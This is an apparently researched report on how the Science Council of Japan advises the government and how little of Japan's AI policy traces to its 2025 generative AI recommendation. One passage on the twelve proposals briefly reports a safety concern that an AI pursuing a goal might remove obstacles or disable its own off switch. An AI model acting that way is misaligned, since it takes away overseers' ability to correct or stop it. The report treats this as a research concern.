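# The Science Council of Japan's influence on Japanese AI policy

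## What is the Science Council of Japan, and how can it advise the government on AI?

The Science Council of Japan (SCJ, 日本学術会議, *Nihon Gakujutsu Kaigi*) is Japan's national academy for all fields of scholarship, from law and philosophy to medicine and engineering. It represents the country's scientists at home and abroad, and it has advised the government since January 1949. It was an organ of the state until 1 October 2026, when it became a special corporation, a legal person with its own statute. It is now outside the state administration, but the government still funds and oversees it.

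Artificial intelligence is one of dozens of subjects on which the SCJ gives advice, and several newer bodies are more directly involved in Japan's AI policy. How much influence the SCJ's advice can have depends on who its members are, how much money it has, which documents it can issue and who receives them.

### An academy inside the state

The *Act on the Science Council of Japan* (*日本学術会議法*, 1948) put the SCJ under the prime minister's jurisdiction and funded it from the national treasury, but required it to perform its duties independently. Those duties included deliberating on important scientific questions and helping put the results into practice.

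At first, Japan's scientists elected the SCJ's members. Learned societies took over the nominations in 1984, and sitting members have chosen their successors since October 2005, according to the SCJ's slides for its outside evaluators (SCJ, 2026). The SCJ has been under the prime minister except from 2001 to 2005, when it was under the internal affairs minister.

In its last years as a state organ, the SCJ had 210 members, who served six-year terms and retired at 70. Every three years, the prime minister appointed half the members on the SCJ's recommendation. It also had 1,900 to 2,000 part-time associate members. Each member belonged to one of three sections: humanities and social sciences, life sciences, or science and engineering. Thirty standing committees covered individual disciplines, and one of them, the Committee on Informatics, prepared the SCJ's 2025 recommendation on generative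 AI. All members met twice a year in the General Assembly, the highest decision-making body, and a 16-person Executive Board met monthly.

A secretariat of 50 posts supported the SCJ. In a paper on its organisation after incorporation, the SCJ conceded that it made poor use of these officials. Some of them know from experience how ministries make and carry out policy, but they only corrected the form of draft advice.

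The SCJ's budget was tight and shrank over two decades. A chart in its slides, covering 2003 to 2025, shows the total falling from a peak of ¥1,462 million in the 2000s to ¥1,049 million in 2020 and ¥949 million in both 2023 and 2024. The total then appears to jump to ¥1,201 million in 2025, but this is weak evidence of a recovery because 2025 seems to be one of the years the chart marks as including the cost of renewing the membership. The SCJ was then preparing to choose 125 people for the new corporation, and about ¥182 million of the ¥252 million increase was for members' travel, members' allowances and international meetings. Earlier renewal years brought much smaller rises, though, so part of the increase probably has another cause, most likely preparation for incorporation.

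### What the SCJ can issue

Until its incorporation, the SCJ followed a procedural code, *意思の表出等の作成手続について*, which its Executive Board adopted in December 2021. The code distinguishes eight forms of advice. The most important distinction is between a *kankoku* and a *teigen*, though their official English names, "Recommendation to the Government" and "Recommendation", obscure it. A *kankoku*, or formal recommendation, is the strongest advice the SCJ can give without being asked, and is for matters on which it sees a need to press the government hard for action. A *teigen*, or plain recommendation, is a published proposal to the government, other institutions or society at large.

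The table lists the forms of advice roughly from heaviest to lightest. The counts come from the SCJ's lists for its 25th term (October 2020 to September 2023) and its 26th term up to 5 February 2026.

| Form | Who approves it | How it reaches the government | 25th term | 26th term, to Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a formal government consultation (*tōshin*) | General Assembly | President hands it to whoever asked | 0 | 0 |
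| Formal recommendation (*kankoku*) | General Assembly | President hands it to the prime minister, with copies to all other ministers | 1 | 0 |
| Request (*yōbō*) or statement (*seimei*) | General Assembly | Official letter to each minister | 3 | 3 |
| Recommendation (*teigen*) | Executive Board | Official letter to each minister | 8 | 6 |
| Response to a less formal enquiry (*kaitō*) | Executive Board | President hands or sends it to the enquirer | 3 | 0 |
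| Opinion (*kenkai*) of a section, committee or subcommittee | Committee on scientific advice | Office memo to ministries | 37 | 2 |
| Report (*hōkoku*) of a section, committee or subcommittee | Usually the parent section or committee | Office memo to ministries | 27 | 5 |

The Executive Board could act in place of the General Assembly in urgent cases. The president could also choose a different way to deliver any document.

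The top two rows are nearly empty. In more than five years, the SCJ answered no formal government consultations on any subject. Its one formal recommendation, in April 2023, was about reform of the SCJ itself. The three responses dealt with research conditions at universities, the digital transformation of research, and peer review. The SCJ therefore gave any advice on AI in those years on its own initiative, through the channels in the middle and lower rows.

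The government does not have to respond to advice from the Science Council of Japan (SCJ). Under the 1948 Act, the government "may" consult the SCJ, the SCJ "may" make recommendations, and the government "may" explain its views if the SCJ asks. Articles 38 and 39 of the new Science Council of Japan Act (*日本学術会議法*, 2025), in force since 1 October 2026, keep the powers to consult and recommend but add no duty to respond. When the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the new law, committees of both houses attached legally non-binding resolutions calling on the government to respect the intent of the SCJ's formal recommendations and answers.

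The new law changes the procedure for the SCJ's strongest forms of advice. Article 36 requires a General Assembly vote on every answer and every formal recommendation, with no exception for urgency. The SCJ now has to gather at least half its members before it can issue either, even on a subject that moves as fast as AI.

Neither statute provides for plain recommendations (*teigen*). They are based on the SCJ's internal rules, and their meaning has changed. Before 2022, a field-specific committee or subcommittee could publish a *teigen* in its own name. *科学的助言機能・「提言」等の在り方の見直しについて（案）* (2021), a proposal from the Executive Board, reserved the label for advice in the name of the whole academy and moved committee-level advice into the new category of opinion. Two *teigen* can therefore differ in authority. One from 2020 may carry the authority of a single subcommittee, while the 2025 generative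 AI recommendation carries that of the SCJ.

Getting a recommendation out takes several rounds. The 2021 code lays out the sequence:

1. A committee or subcommittee notifies the committee on scientific advice of its topic. That committee compares the topic with the SCJ's output of the past ten years and comments.
2. The drafters submit an outline. The committee on scientific advice checks, among other things, whether a learned society could do the job instead, whether the text has a clear addressee, and whether it treats objections fairly.
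3. If the draft comes from a subcommittee, the parent committee reviews it.
4. The committee on scientific advice reviews it again, as a rule with a specialist from outside the SCJ.
5. The Executive Board approves the text or sends it back.

A checklist for drafters also covers whether they have a particular government office in mind. In the term that began in October 2023, the SCJ tried to speed up the process of preparing advice. According to its annual report for 2024–25 (2025), drafters could submit the topic and outline together, which saved a round of comments. The report also lists generative AI among the subjects on which the SCJ wanted to give advice quickly.

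Follow-up is the weak point of the SCJ's advisory process. The committee that wrote a recommendation must assess its own work, in a follow-up report one year after publication and an impact report within three years. The impact report for the 2025 generative AI recommendation is due by February 2028. In its paper on the period after incorporation, the SCJ acknowledged that it has long had trouble getting its advice put into effect, and proposed measuring its impact on policy more systematically.

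### Ways into government

The SCJ's best access to government was its president's seat on the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), the Cabinet Office council that sets national science and technology policy. The seat gave the national academy a regular place in the government's main science forum, but its president was only one of many members. CSTI's *基本計画専門調査会 委員名簿* (2025), the March 2025 membership list of the panel preparing the next national science and technology plan, includes eight CSTI members, among them then SCJ president Mamoru Mitsuishi, and 15 outside specialists.

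It is hard to tell what a president achieved in that seat. Mitsuishi was also present on 26 June 2025, when seven CSTI members spent 22 minutes on the new SCJ law. CSTI's *日本学術会議の在り方に関する政策討議（第１６回）議事概要* (2025) records that the press had to leave before the discussion, and the published summaries of this series of meetings do not name the speakers.

The SCJ's president qualified for the seat as the head of a state administrative organ, but the SCJ stopped being one when it was incorporated on 1 October 2026. The president now needs another basis for a seat, such as a personal appointment as an expert. The government could have added a category for the heads of "related organisations" but chose not to. In an April 2025 statement, reproduced in the SCJ's slides, the General Assembly reported a suspicion that the government wanted to keep scientists' voices at a distance. The Diet passed the bill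 unamended two months later.

The SCJ can also present its work to government panels if invited. Unlike a letter to every minister, a presentation reaches people while they are drafting a plan. The SCJ appeared before CSTI's planning panel on 17 January and 25 July 2025. It published its generative AI recommendation six weeks after the January appearance, so only the July one could have drawn on the finished text.

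The SCJ reaches the prime minister in person through the G7. Each year the national academies of the G7 countries meet as the G-Science Academies and agree on joint statements for their leaders. Under its 2021 code, the SCJ treats these statements like formal recommendations, so its president delivers them by hand. On 12 June 2025, the day after the Diet passed the SCJ law, Mitsuishi and vice-president Junko Hibiya gave Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba that year's statements, one of which concerned advanced technologies and data security. By default, the SCJ sends recommendations that it writes for Japan alone by letter instead.

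### The other bodies in Japan's AI policy

CSTI is the oldest of them, dating from the reorganisation of the central ministries in January 2001. It took its present name in 2014. The prime minister chairs it. Its formal role is to deliberate and advise, and the Cabinet adopts the national plans it prepares, but its advice comes close to a decision because ministers are among its members.

The AI Strategy Council is a panel of outside experts that the Cabinet Office set up in May 2023. Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, links its creation to the interest in AI risks that followed the release of ChatGPT. The council advises the government, and ministries turn its advice into guidelines and bills.

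The AI Strategic Headquarters makes the decisions and directs AI policy across the ministries. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 created it, and it began work once the Act was fully in force in September 2025. It is also responsible for the AI Basic Plan, the national plan that the Act requires. Minoru Kiuchi (2025) said in *日本の最新の科学技術政策*, a presentation he gave as science minister, that the prime minister chairs the headquarters and every cabinet minister is a member. As an academy, the SCJ has no seat there and can influence the headquarters only from outside.

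The AI Safety Institute (AISI) carries out policy. The government launched it in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency under the economy ministry. It develops standards and methods for evaluating AI safety, publishes guidance and works with its counterparts abroad. Kiuchi listed 13 government offices and five research organisations as AISI's partners, but the SCJ was not among them.

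The Hiroshima AI Process is a negotiation among governments and, unlike the others, has no standing organisation. The G7 began it in 2023 under Japan's presidency, and it answers to the G7 governments. It produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, both voluntary, and left each country to apply them.

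## What has the Science Council told the government about AI?

The SCJ's general advice on AI is in one document, its 2025 recommendation on generative AI. Its other advice in this area is either narrower or written jointly with the academies of other G7 countries.

### From self-driving cars to generative AI

The SCJ's work in 2023 that was closest to AI was on automated driving. Its slides list a May opinion on the ethical, legal and social problems of automated driving, and a September recommendation on bringing it into everyday use. In August and September, subcommittees also issued opinions on a safe digital society and on statistics in university courses on data science and AI. None of the four titles mentions generative AI, although ChatGPT had been public since November 2022.

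In April 2024, the G-Science Academies issued a broader joint statement on AI and society, with twelve points for policymakers. Some are uncontroversial: AI systems should be reliable, people should share fairly in the benefits, and citizens should understand the technology. The academies also expected demand to grow for public assurances of safety before deployment as AI systems became more capable and harder to control. They called autonomous weapons an urgent ethical and military concern, and warned that open-source release of large models brings benefits and a risk of misuse. In July 2024, the academies of the G20 countries issued a joint statement that also covered the ethics and social effects of AI.

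The SCJ structured its own recommendation around the G7 statement. Sadao Kurohashi, who heads the National Institute of Informatics (NII), a public research institute, was a secretary of the SCJ's Committee on Informatics and presented the committee's plan in July 2024. In his slides, *生成AIに関する提言に向けて* (2024), he assigned all twelve of the statement's points to sections of the planned chapters on risks and proposals.

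### The twelve proposals

The Science Council of Japan's *生成AIを受容・活用する社会の実現に向けて* (2025) makes twelve proposals, in four groups of three. They are based on the view that Japan should actively develop and use generative AI while taking care over the risks, and should lead the world in designing a society where people and AI coexist.

| Group | Proposal | Most concrete element |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Make generative AI a national strategy | A budget for it, and stronger support for open research |
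| Research and development | Strengthen the research base and international links | Access to public data, and data sharing with industry |
| Research and development | Make development transparent and help shape global rules | Guidelines and joint research on AI systems that set themselves harmful sub-goals |
| Operation | Protect models from attack | Proof from developers that nobody has tampered with a model |
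| Operation | Minimise risks and respond quickly to problems | Checks on a model's technical and ethical properties before use |
| Operation | Put human needs before market forces | Priority for problems such as the environment and inequality |
| Institutional design | Make governance agile and involve many parties | Controls that each company designs to fit its role and risks |
| Institutional design | Change the government's role | Lighter penalties for companies that help accident investigations, and quick compensation for victims |
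| Institutional design | Change the role of companies | Disclosure to the government and citizens, with top managers responsible |
| Education | Train people for a society with AI | Specialists in AI, supercomputing and networks, including outside the big cities |
| Education | Redesign education around AI | A national policy for active use of AI in education |
| Education | Connect academic fields and industry | AI literacy for scientists |

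None of the proposals names a responsible ministry, a sum of money or a deadline.

The SCJ's most developed proposals, on institutional design, rest on a technical argument. Developers make models safer by fine-tuning them, or training them further on examples of good answers. The SCJ pointed out that a fine-tuned model is still a black box, so nobody can fully guarantee accurate or safe output. Society therefore has to be able to deal with failures when they happen. The risks also change too fast for a law that spells out every duty in advance. The SCJ concluded that Japan should combine guidelines with binding law, and that each company should choose its own controls based on whether it develops, supplies or uses AI and whom it could harm. Such governance is "agile" because companies and officials keep revising it as they learn.

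The SCJ wanted accident investigators to understand what went wrong and improve the system, rather than put all the blame on one person or company. It suggested changing criminal liability and administrative fines. A company that met a recognised standard might escape penalties altogether, and one that handed over information and helped find the cause might have its penalties waived or reduced. The SCJ also said victims should be able to get compensation quickly and cheaply.

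A ministry could start work from these ideas, but it would have to decide who sets the standard, who pays the compensation, and how to stop careless companies from relying on leniency. The SCJ did not discuss these questions, and it called the lighter penalties only "worth considering". The official English summary, *Towards a Society that Embraces and Utilizes Generative AI* (2025), mentions cooperation in investigations but leaves out the lighter penalties, which are the SCJ's most specific suggestion.

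The SCJ was cautious about new regulation. It wanted the government to check first that a risk was serious enough to need a rule, and that the rule would not single out AI for stricter treatment. It also wanted public debate from the earliest stage of assessing a policy's impact. It said companies should disclose information of sufficient quality and quantity and act on the responses, but it did not specify what they should disclose or propose making disclosure a legal duty.

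The SCJ based its case for national investment in AI research on the cost of training models. It calculated that the computing power used to develop leading models was growing sixteenfold every two years, while the amount a given sum could buy only doubled. Spending therefore had to rise about eightfold every two years. The SCJ also called for specialists because people who understood both AI and supercomputing were very scarce. It took a clearer position on education. It described existing AI policies as somewhat defensive and wanted a national policy that encouraged active use, but only after careful debate about cheating, dependence on AI and other risks.

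Much of the rest is uncontroversial, since few governments would object to secure models, international cooperation or human-centred AI. Even agile governance was close to existing policy, because Japan had so far relied mainly on non-binding guidance.

The SCJ left some of its stronger ideas out of its twelve proposals. In the chapter on industry, it described certification by independent bodies as urgent, but none of the proposals includes it. Nor do any of them directly address the G7 academies' point about public assurances of safety before deployment. The SCJ did take up one concern from AI safety research, that an AI system pursuing a goal might remove obstacles or disable its own off switch, and proposed guidelines and more research in response.

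### Who wrote it, and what they left out

The ten members of the Committee on Informatics, chaired by Shinji Shimojo, led the work. All ten belonged to the SCJ's science and engineering section. Another 23 people helped, 20 of them from outside the SCJ. They included professors from the law schools of Hitotsubashi, Kyoto and Kobe universities, and people from the telecoms group NTT and the AI companies Preferred Networks and SB Intuitions. Others came from public research institutes, especially NII.

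The lawyers probably made a difference. Kurohashi's July 2024 plan had only three groups of proposals, none on institutional design, so the SCJ's most original advice took shape during the writing.

NII's large role raises the question of a conflict of interest. Kurohashi and seven of the 23 helpers held posts there. NII also runs LLM-jp, a project to build open Japanese language models. The SCJ cited LLM-jp as an example of open development, asked the state to support open research, and named an NII symposium series among the activities worth supporting. These ties do not make the advice wrong, but the document contains no declaration of interests. Vice-president Hiroyasu Iso told members in October 2025 that foreign academies require such declarations, and that the SCJ was considering guidelines for its next term.

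The document is limited mainly to AI in cyberspace and leaves out cases where AI acts on the physical world, such as self-driving cars, factory automation and medical robots. The omission of self-driving cars mattered less because the SCJ had published its recommendation on them 17 months earlier.

The published text also excludes military applications, in a single sentence that gives no reason. Kurohashi's plan had still put the G7 academies' point on autonomous weapons in the chapter on risks. The SCJ told its own government less about military uses than it had already agreed to say jointly with other academies.

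### Why it took ten months

Kurohashi told the General Assembly in October 2025 that the recommendation took three months to plan, three to write and four to review, according to the Science Council of Japan's transcript, *第195回総会速記録* (2025). The committee discussed the structure on 22 April 2024, an outline on 5 July and a draft on 22 October. The Executive Board approved the final text on 27 February 2025.

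Kurohashi had planned publication for the end of November 2024. The draft reached the committee in October, as planned, so the three-month delay came during review. The text mainly describes the technology as it stood between August and October 2024, though the drafters added some later events, such as President Trump's repeal of the Biden administration's order on AI in January 2025.

This was fast by the SCJ's standards, but journalists at the press conference on 27 February asked why it had taken so long. Kurohashi later told members that finding evidence for every claim takes time, but he accepted that the public might see the matter differently. The recommendation also had to compete for attention with a statement on the government's plans to incorporate the SCJ, which President Mitsuishi read out at the same press conference, according to the SCJ's notice to members.

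Iso, who was responsible for scientific advice, thought the review could be faster. He told the General Assembly that Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, had said two stages of review were good for quality, but that her own academy used only one. Iso said the SCJ would consider combining its stages in the next term.

### What the SCJ's members thought was missing

The General Assembly did not discuss the recommendation until 27 October 2025, eight months after publication, because the SCJ had postponed Kurohashi's talk from April. By then he had to add slides on AI agents that could write research papers and on robots that could do housework.

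The main complaint was that the recommendation came from too few fields. Mitsuru Haga, from the humanities and social sciences section, asked why his section had played so little part in a text that called for human-centred AI and dialogue between disciplines. Shimojo replied that the committee had been in a hurry and had brought in legal experts. Haga said that law was important but AI also needed *The Tale of Genji*, a classic of Japanese literature.

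Kazuto Kato, a life sciences member whom the SCJ has since elected president, wanted more attention to people's daily lives, and gave the example of digital recreations of the dead. He also asked whether a digital twin, a computer model of a particular person, could help establish the wishes of an unconscious patient near the end of life. He thought such questions would need the full involvement of the humanities and social sciences. Tadashi Otsuka, another member, worried that children and young people would become dependent on AI. The recommendation lists strong dependence among its concerns for education but includes no measures to prevent it.

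Noyuri Mima, also from the humanities and social sciences section, regretted that the science and engineering section had written the text alone. She wanted the SCJ to move faster, too. She said that chatbots were already affecting the mental health of children and adults around the world, and that the SCJ could not wait for laws. She suggested emergency statements and "red lines" that AI must not cross. Shimojo said that he would ask the president to move in that direction. It is hard to meet both of her requests with a single long document, because a wider group would need more time to write it. A short warning about one danger would be quicker to write, but the SCJ had not tried this for AI.

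Vice-president Nobuko Saigusa, who had asked the committee for an early text, gave the fullest reply. She said the SCJ would ideally have examined the subject across every field, but to act quickly, it had to start from what the Hiroshima AI Process and the G-Science Academies had already agreed. She added that committees could then produce further documents on literature, education, daily life and human creativity.

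Her answer explains why so much of the recommendation is familiar. The SCJ's first aim was a shared understanding among its members, and it took much of the content from international agreements that the Japanese government had helped to negotiate or had already received. Only the proposals on accidents and compensation went further.

### What has followed since March 2025

The further documents that Saigusa hoped for are hard to find. The SCJ's slides list four more recommendations, two opinions and five reports between the generative AI recommendation and 5 February 2026, and none has AI in its title. The SCJ's lists of opinions and reports show 11 opinions dated from 30 July to 10 September 2026 and 13 reports dated from 8 May to 7 September, and none of these has AI in its title either.

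A document's title doesn't always show whether it covers AI. A July 2026 opinion on education data and a May 2026 report on teaching informatics, both from subcommittees linked to the Committee on Informatics, may each deal partly with AI. The nearest international successor to the 2024 statement is the G-Science Academies' 2025 statement on advanced technologies and data security.

The SCJ has been more active in organising events. It held a public symposium on the recommendation in July 2025, and Shimojo said that members from his committee and the humanities section began discussing AI governance the next day. The SCJ and Miraikan, a national science museum in Tokyo, also announced *AIとワタシの未来予想図* (2026), a symposium on AI for school and university students to be held on 8 August 2026. The speakers were to come from engineering, the life sciences, and the humanities and social sciences,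 a mix of fields that members had found lacking in the SCJ's advice to the government.

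## Who made Japan's AI policy, and how much of it can be traced to the Science Council?

The Cabinet Office, the expert panels around it, the governing party and the G7 made most of Japan's AI policy. The Science Council gave its general advice late in the process, and no evidence so far links a government decision to that advice.

When advice influences policy, usually a government document cites it, a government panel invites its authors to present it, or a policy text changes in the direction they wanted after the advice is published. The SCJ's recommendations routinely go to every minister, so delivery alone is not evidence of influence. Similar wording is weak evidence, because the SCJ and the Cabinet Office worked from the same G7 documents and would probably both have asked for transparent, human-centred AI even if neither had read the other's work. A match is stronger evidence if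 the idea is unusual and no earlier government text contains it.

### Who decided what

| Date | Decision | Body behind it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | AI Technology Strategy | AI Technology Strategy Council, on Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's instruction |
| March 2019 | Social Principles of Human-Centric AI | Council for the Promotion of Integrated Innovation Strategies |
| June 2019 | AI Strategy 2019 | AI Strategy Implementation Council |
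| April 2022 | AI Strategy 2022 | New AI Strategy Study Council |
| May 2023 | Issues paper on generative AI | AI Strategy Council |
| December 2023 | Policy framework of the Hiroshima AI Process | G7 ministers and leaders |
| February 2024 | AISI | Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, through the AI Strategy Council |
| April 2024 | AI Guidelines for Business | Internal affairs and economy ministries, on the AI Strategy Council's instruction |
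| 26 December 2024 | Interim report on AI legislation | Study group under the AI Strategy Council |
| 27 February 2025 | Generative AI recommendation | SCJ |
| 28 February 2025 | Bill for the AI Promotion Act | Cabinet Office and Cabinet |
| December 2025 | First AI Basic Plan, and guidelines under the Act | AI Strategic Headquarters |
| 7 July 2026 | New council to reform the law on AI | Digital administrative and fiscal reform council |
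| 14 July 2026 | Second AI Basic Plan | AI Strategic Headquarters and Cabinet |

The SCJ does not appear in Ichikawa's table of strategies, guidelines and institutions since 2015, or in *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026), the Cabinet Office's slides on the current state of AI policy.

The SCJ's best position in government was its president's seat on CSTI, but CSTI was somewhat removed from the decisions on AI and did not issue any of these documents either. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), for example, credits the 2019 Social Principles to the Council for the Promotion of Integrated Innovation Strategies. That council is a group of ministers under the chief cabinet secretary, and it coordinates the work of several policy bodies, including CSTI.

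Ichikawa found that the government's only AI expertise was in the internal affairs and economy ministries, and that even this was limited. The Cabinet Office wrote national strategies with staff on short-term loan, mostly from those two ministries. It also paid little attention to governance, which was the subject of only 2.5% of the sentences in AI Strategy 2022, compared with 65% in the European Union's 2020 white paper on AI. The SCJ, whose members include lawyers, philosophers and doctors, could have helped, but it didn't issue its own general advice until nearly three years later.

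Several of the SCJ's points had appeared 21 months earlier in the AI Strategy Council's *Tentative Summary of AI Issues*, published in May 2023, the council's first month. The summary built explicitly on AI Strategy 2022, the Social Principles and the vision of trustworthy AI that the G7 agreed at Hiroshima. The council wanted developers to assess their own risks and disclose information, and the government to respond in an "agile" way together with many stakeholders. It also counted Japan's "positive images of robots and AI" among the country's advantages. Both bodies were probably drawing on ideas that were already common among Japanese specialists.

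The Hiroshima AI Process also began that month, and the AI Strategy Council promised to contribute to it. G7 ministers completed the policy framework in December 2023, and G7 leaders endorsed it. The AI Guidelines for Business then followed its code of conduct.

The Cabinet Office traces AISI to an instruction that Kishida gave at the AI Strategy Council's seventh meeting, in December 2023. The UK and the US had set up their own institutes a month earlier.

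### One day before the bill

The SCJ published its recommendation on 27 February 2025, and the Cabinet approved the AI bill the next day (*Japan's Cabinet approves AI bill to balance risk management, R&D*, The Peninsula, 2025). Officials had already been working on the bill for months.

The idea of a law came from the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), whose AI project team outlined a bill in February 2024. In May the AI Strategy Council decided to discuss legislation. According to The Japan Times, the council was considering rules mainly for developers of generative AI, to prevent uses such as weapons production and terrorism.

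The study group began on 2 August 2024, released a draft interim report on 26 December and submitted the final version on 4 February 2025, according to a chronology by the lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka in *AI新法を読み解く* (2025). By December the group had softened its approach, and The Japan Times reported that it wanted to limit regulation to areas where companies would not act voluntarily. The government had already moved towards lighter regulation before the SCJ also urged caution about new rules.

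The Cabinet Office was drafting the law at the same time. Its December 2024 outline for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets government bills, already contained the four basic principles, the national plan and the headquarters that are now in the Act. By 20 January 2025, officials were answering the bureau's questions about phrasing, such as when to write measures "for" promoting AI rather than measures "concerning" it.

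The study group could in theory have seen an earlier draft of the Science Council of Japan's recommendation, since contributors were writing it while the group was at work. But the only documented borrowing is by the Council, which summarised the interim report in its recommendation, including the report's call for quick legislation.

The Act is therefore a poor test of whether officials listened to the SCJ. The Diet's debate, the guidelines under the Act and both AI Basic Plans came later, and the SCJ could have influenced any of them.

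### Accidents, compensation and disclosure

The SCJ suggested lighter penalties for companies that help accident investigators. The interim report had already proposed that the government investigate serious problems and have a legal basis for asking businesses to cooperate and provide information. The Act is close to the interim report's proposal. According to the government's outline, the state can analyse and investigate cases in which AI infringes people's rights and give guidance, and businesses must cooperate with its measures.

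But the Act contains no penalties, so the SCJ's idea of using leniency to encourage companies to cooperate would not work under it. Japan would have to build the idea into its criminal law or its rules on administrative fines.

The SCJ also wanted quick compensation for victims. In *AI技術をめぐる日本の科学技術法政策の動向と本質的課題* (2025), the legal scholar Nakayama criticised the Act for not making clear who is liable when an AI product injures someone. The second AI Basic Plan goes a little further than the Act. The Cabinet Office's summary of the plan lists responsibility between people and AI as a subject for study, but does not mention compensation.

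Even this small step more likely came from the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) than from the SCJ. Two months earlier, the white paper had called for rules on liability, certification and insurance for AI that acts in the physical world, a field the SCJ had largely left out.

On 7 July 2026, the government announced a council to overhaul the legal frameworks for developing and using AI (Jiji Press, *Japan to Launch AI-Linked Reform Promotion Council*, 2026). It will replace a digital reform council from Kishida's time. The SCJ's ideas on penalties and compensation would fit the new council's task, but nothing in the announcement connects the council with the SCJ.

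The government and the SCJ broadly agreed on disclosure, but the government took its position first. In 2023 the AI Strategy Council asked developers to disclose information, and the December 2024 outline of the bill listed transparency among its principles. In May 2025 the Cabinet committee of the Diet's upper house attached a non-binding resolution to the bill in which, as Nakayama notes, it warned the government against demanding excessive disclosure from businesses.

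The first item of the same resolution is the best candidate for SCJ influence. It asks the government to promote research on alignment, which means making AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes. Three months earlier, the SCJ had said it was extremely important for AI to act this way and had asked for research on AI systems that do not. The principles in the December 2024 outline did not mention alignment. The timing and content of the item are consistent with SCJ influence, but alignment is a standard term in AI research, and the item cites the 2019 Social Principles, not the SCJ.

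The second AI Basic Plan also promises "responsible agile governance", which sounds like the SCJ's proposals on institutional design. But the LDP had used almost the same phrase in its white paper two months earlier, and the government had wanted an agile approach since at least 2023.

The government moved away from the SCJ's advice on early public debate. The public had four weeks to comment on the interim report, over the New Year holidays of 2024–25. It had less than a week to comment on the draft of the second AI Basic Plan in June 2026, according to a complaint by the Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation. The federation asked for about a month and said it had made a similar complaint about the guidelines under the Act.

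### No known citation or hearing

A web search found no government text that cites the SCJ's recommendation, but it could easily have missed a remark in a Diet debate, a paper for the AI Strategy Council or a line in the full AI Basic Plan. The SCJ's own impact report is not due until February 2028.

In other cases, though, the government does name the examples it draws on. The first AI Basic Plan called for a much stronger AISI, and the Cabinet Office intends to roughly double AISI's staff, using Britain's AI Security Institute as the benchmark. The AI Strategy Council and the upper house committee both named the Social Principles.

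The SCJ can also get a hearing when its subject matches a panel's work. Its January 2025 presentation to CSTI's planning panel covered its recommendation on the next national science and technology plan. Its July presentation covered research capacity, four months before the SCJ published its recommendation on that subject. The SCJ's slides for outside evaluators list generative AI alongside these two subjects as an urgent topic, but show no presentation on it. The SCJ had good reason to tell its evaluators about one, so there probably was none, although an informal briefing is possible. The two presentations show that the SCJ had access to CSTI, but not that CSTI changed its plan as a result.

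Kurohashi did not claim any effect on policy either. The follow-up he described to the General Assembly in October 2025 was the SCJ's own symposium in July. He described the AI Promotion Act as a law to promote AI, somewhere between the British and European approaches, and did not say the SCJ had contributed to it. Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible for the SCJ, opened the meeting and mentioned generative AI as one of its topics, but left for other duties before he spoke.

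### How the governing party compares

The LDP claims much more credit. In *AI White Paper 2.0*, its AI and web3 subcommittee wrote that the party's earlier white papers had been "reliably translated into real policy". The subcommittee said the party had proposed the legal framework that became the AI Promotion Act, and listed the AI Strategy Council, the Hiroshima AI Process and the business guidelines as progress since the first white paper in spring 2023.

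The party is praising its own work here, and the record supports only part of the claim. Its February 2024 outline would have required businesses with advanced AI systems to notify and report to the government. The party got a law, but the Act contains no new regulations of this kind. The Hiroshima AI Process needed the agreement of the other G7 governments. AISI followed the British and American institutes, and Kishida, who ordered it, led both the government and the party, so their influence is hard to separate.

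The evidence of the party's influence is stronger for the second AI Basic Plan. The party's white paper of May 2026 centred on "AI sovereignty", AI for particular industries and for robots, and an "AI transformation" of all of society. All of these are central to the plan that the Cabinet approved in July. Party members and officials may have developed the ideas together, so the shared vocabulary does not show who had them first. Still, the match is far more specific than any found for the SCJ, and the party's leaders sat in the Cabinet that approved the plan.

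### Influence through individual experts

Indirect influence is harder to rule out, because officials might well consult several of the 33 people who worked on the SCJ's recommendation anyway. These include Kurohashi; Naoto Ikegai, a law professor; Daisuke Okanohara, the chief research officer of Preferred Networks; and Hiroki Habuka, who teaches law at Kyoto University and runs a company called Smart Governance.

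The clearest link is through Kurohashi's institute, NII, which is one of AISI's five research partners, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025). A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy for AISI. NII can offer AISI technical work such as AnswerCarefully, a dataset for training Japanese language models to handle 12 kinds of harmful content. If AISI used this dataset, Kurohashi, who helped write the SCJ's recommendation, would have helped shape policy, but as the head of NII. NII's role in AISI's work also didn't depend on the recommendation, which came out a year after AISI opened.

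The same goes for any contributor who advises a government panel. Officials choose these advisers for their expertise, and the advisers would probably say much the same if the SCJ had published nothing. The SCJ would deserve credit if its discussions had changed their views, or if they had presented its proposals in its name. Lighter penalties for cooperative companies and quick compensation for victims would be the easiest ideas to trace to the SCJ, because the AI Strategy Council did not propose either in 2023. Neither is in the government's outline of the Act or its summary of the second AI Basic Plan.

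## Has the Science Council lost standing as an adviser, and what do outside observers say?

The SCJ's relations with the government became much worse after 2020. It is harder to show that this reduced the SCJ's influence over AI policy, because the council had no visible part in that policy before 2020 either.

### From the 2020 refusal to the new corporation

In October 2020, Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga appointed 99 of the SCJ's 105 nominees and refused the other six. All six came from the humanities and social sciences, and several had publicly opposed government bills. Suga did not explain his objection to any of them.

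In April 2021, the SCJ asked the government to resolve the dispute, but the government turned to reforming the SCJ. The SCJ's slides for its evaluators list the steps that followed. The Cabinet Office published a reform policy in December 2022, and the SCJ asked it to reconsider two weeks later. In April 2023, the SCJ issued its formal recommendation on the reform and a statement calling for open talks instead of hasty legislation. The government set up a panel of outside experts that August. In December 2023, a year before the panel published its final report, the government decided to incorporate the SCJ. The Cabinet approved the bill on 7 March 2025, eight days after the SCJ published its recommendation on generative AI, and the Diet passed it on 11 June.

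The next day, President Mitsuishi called the outcome very regrettable. He said the two sides should have worked out the reform together, but had instead begun discussing it after the refusal had damaged trust. His slides on incorporation, *法人化に関する対応状況と今後の予定* (2025), reproduce the statement.

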